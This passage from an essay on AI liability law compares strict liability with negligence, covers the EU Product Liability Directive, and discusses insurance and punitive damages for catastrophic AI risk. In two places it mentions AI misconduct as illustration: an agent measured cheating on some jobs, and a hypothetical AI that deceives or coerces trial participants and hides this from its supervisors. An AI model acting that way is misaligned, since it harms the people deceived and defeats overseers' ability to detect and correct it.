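Strict liability also helps people who can't prove what went wrong. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that American courts adopted it for defective products partly because injured people had trouble proving that manufacturers were negligent. The paper describes it as workable for AI when nobody can identify who was at fault, which is the gap Selbst described. *Acting with AI* (2026) favors examining how a person and an AI system worked together, but acknowledges that strict liability compensates victims better when no evidence of how they did so survives.

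Strict liability also spares a court from deciding what a reasonable company would have foreseen, so hindsight bias is less likely to affect the verdict. Weil adds that negligence law requires companies only to follow established safety practices, while a company that pays for every harm it causes benefits from inventing better ones.

### The case for judging whether conduct was reasonable

Opponents of strict liability argue that it is unfair to treat a company that chose a good system, tested it and watched it closely like one that did none of this. Supporters reply that compensation is not punishment, and that when neither the company nor the patient is to blame, the company should pay because it profits from the system. This reply is persuasive for a $40,000 hospital bill, but less so if the payment would bankrupt a small developer or if the public would take it as proof of wrongdoing.

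A negligence rule can also give companies a stronger reason to take a particular precaution than strict liability does. Suppose an $80 check would cut the expected harm from a job from $200 to $100. Under strict liability, the company expects to pay $180 with the check and $200 without it, so checking saves only $20. Under negligence, a company that checks owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it pays $80 with the check and expects to pay $200 without it, a saving of $120. A manager who wrongly believed that the check cost $110 would skip it under strict liability but still do it under negligence. As with the duty to inquire, this advantage disappears if reviewers seldom notice that a company skipped the check.

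In public debate, the most influential objection to strict liability is that it would keep useful systems out of use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) observes that American law has limited liability for many innovative technologies, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and most software. These examples show that such limits often accompany innovation, but they don't show how much of it would have happened without them.

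Weil answers that strict liability discourages a system only if its risks exceed its benefits, and that governments can subsidise systems whose benefits go largely to other people. But his answer depends on the alternative to AI carrying the same liability, which it often doesn't. In the earlier medical example, doctors working alone missed a disease in 20 of every 1,000 patients, and 10 of those mistakes were careless. Suppose an AI system would cut the missed cases to 12. If the hospital is strictly liable for the AI system's errors but liable only for its doctors' carelessness, it pays 12 patients with the system and 10 without it, so it would save money by refusing a system that spares eight patients a missed diagnosis. Applying strict liability to both would remove the problem, since the hospital would then pay 12 patients with the system and 20 without it.

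In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) accepts a role for negligence but does not think it sufficient, and calls for strong regulation before harm occurs. Where such regulation is missing, Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis of liability for developing and releasing foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build other systems on.

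### Where European product law draws the line

The EU is about to extend its strict liability for defective products to software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Its 1985 predecessor still governs earlier products.

Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The test applies to the product, not to people's decisions as in a prudence review. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so an AI system can harm someone without being defective. Courts will consider the system's instructions, its foreseeable uses, the needs of its users and its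 ability to keep learning after release. They cannot find a product defective solely because a better one exists or appears later, which protects developers from one kind of hindsight.

If the dialysis patient lived in the EU, the claim would be against the developer, because a company that only uses a product is not normally liable under the directive. A company is liable as a manufacturer if it built the system for its own use, or substantially modified someone else's and put it into service. The developer's warning about handwriting would count in the developer's favour. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so it would not help customers whose only loss was a higher gas bill.

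Courts must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. They must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption. A developer that withholds logs it was ordered to disclose therefore risks a finding that its system was defective.

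The directive still lets manufacturers rely on what was knowable, but only in a narrow sense. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A reasonable manager may skip a search that costs more than it is likely to save, but a manufacturer cannot use that excuse if the science of the day could have revealed the defect. The relevant period also includes the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that released a model in March and could still update it in June may therefore be liable for a defect that researchers learned to detect in June.

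The defence does not fit AI errors well. A developer that has measured its agent cheating on 0.8 percent of jobs can hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the problem. It will be harder to decide whether people are entitled to expect a lower rate.

Countries can also remove the defence. They may keep existing laws that do so and, if the public interest justifies it, add new ones for specific types of product. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

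EU countries have until 9 December to put the directive into national law, and many have been running late. In about August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in early October (press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Since a directive generally binds companies only through national law, people injured in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the older rules for a while.

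American law is less strict about design. It applies truly strict liability to manufacturing defects, such as a crack in a single bottle, but in many states a claim about a faulty design depends on whether a reasonable alternative existed. Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so most complaints about a model will concern its design, and courts in those states will again have to judge what was reasonable.

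### Effects on investment and the adoption of AI

Rules about who pays also affect what companies do next. Burns and colleagues expected that if commissions regularly disallowed large sums, utilities might invest as little as possible, unless commissions also rewarded investment or penalised utilities for not investing. A disallowance large enough to bankrupt a utility could raise its borrowing costs, and customers might pay more than they would have after a smaller penalty. Even without a bankruptcy, Burns and colleagues expected higher bids from builders, more lawsuits, more detailed record keeping and less technical innovation. They declined to predict the net effect on rates, because strict review also spares customers the cost of imprudent decisions and pushes managers to be more efficient.

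Some utilities and their suppliers now make a similar complaint about AI. Colman (2026), in *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators*, reports the view that years of refusals by regulators have discouraged utilities from trying new tools. In 2018, regulators in North Carolina refused to let Duke Energy recover the cost of software and sensors for adjusting voltage, and regulators in Hawaii refused a request for software to connect small local grids. Regulators in Illinois refused a similar request for cloud computing in 2020. Pacific Gas and Electric, which wants to spend $45 million on technology to detect fires and outages, told Colman that it would deploy it more slowly because of regulators' resistance.

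This is weak evidence that prudence reviews deter the use of AI. Much of it comes from companies with products to sell, the three refusals are old, and Colman describes no case in which a commission found a utility imprudent for using AI. Regulators were also trying to hold down rising bills, and consumer advocates worry that utilities want expensive upgrades with few benefits. Utilities have other reasons to hesitate, including cybersecurity, the cost of training staff and uncertainty about which tools work. Strict review can also increase demand for AI. Mishal Thadani, whose company Rhizome Data uses AI to model threats to the grid, said most of its new business came from utilities whose regulators had become "much more diligent" and wanted to see the calculations behind an investment.

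A commission could reduce the fear of review, without weakening the standard, by stating in advance what testing and records it expects. It could also allow review of a manager's failure to adopt a useful tool, so that doing nothing would not always be the safest choice.

### Harms too large to judge afterwards

Liability after the event works only if someone can still bring a claim and someone else can pay it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and advance regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability, but they could not pay for a catastrophe, which favours regulation.

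Suppose a developer worth $10 billion is about to release a model that has a 0.2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is 0.002 × $10 billion, or $20 million. Even under strict liability, it would refuse to spend $100 million on a precaution that removed the whole risk.

Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives or coerces people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 people, or $10 million in total. If a court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would add the expected harm of $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million for each person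 harmed.

The figure depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to measure well. If the true chance was 0.02 percent, the right figure was $200 million. Weil replies that regulators need similar estimates and have to make them earlier, while a jury can learn from how the system failed. That is true, but hindsight bias is likely to inflate the jury's estimate. The figure may also be too low to deter developers fully. If only one in ten such releases led to a revealing accident, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk.

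Current American law would not allow such an award in most cases. Courts generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they resist awards that greatly exceed the actual harm. This award is 200 times the actual harm. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, and concedes that the plan works poorly if a catastrophe is likely to happen without smaller accidents first. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

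Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. To deploy the model, a developer would have to buy a policy or raise enough capital to insure itself. The insurer would examine the risk before any harm occurred, and would probably be more cautious than the developer. But no insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss, so the premium would reflect only the part the insurer had agreed to pay.

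The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the liability of American nuclear operators and requires them to insure up to that limit, which leaves the public exposed to any larger loss. Weil opposes copying this model for AI because nobody yet knows how to guarantee the safety of very capable AI, whereas regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe. Weil therefore wants developers to keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes.

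Others put advance oversight first. According to Weil, who was responding to it, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) treats liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. In 2026 Ramakrishnan went further and called liability "actively perverse" in some respects, a particular concern because society relies on developers to discover the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to investigate and reduce those risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar, 2025) proposes thorough safety documentation, modelled on practice in nuclear energy, aviation software and health care, which would help both an advance review and a later lawsuit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that developers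 could volunteer for certification by private bodies under government supervision, in exchange for protection from liability when customers misuse their models.

A body that approves a decision in advance judges whether it is reasonable before any outcome can distort that judgment. But the body depends on what the developer tells it and what tests can detect, and its approval can become outdated within months. Legislators who create such a body must also specify whether its approval settles who pays. Vermont's utilities had their board's approval for the Hydro-Québec contract but still had to absorb part of the cost when prices fell.
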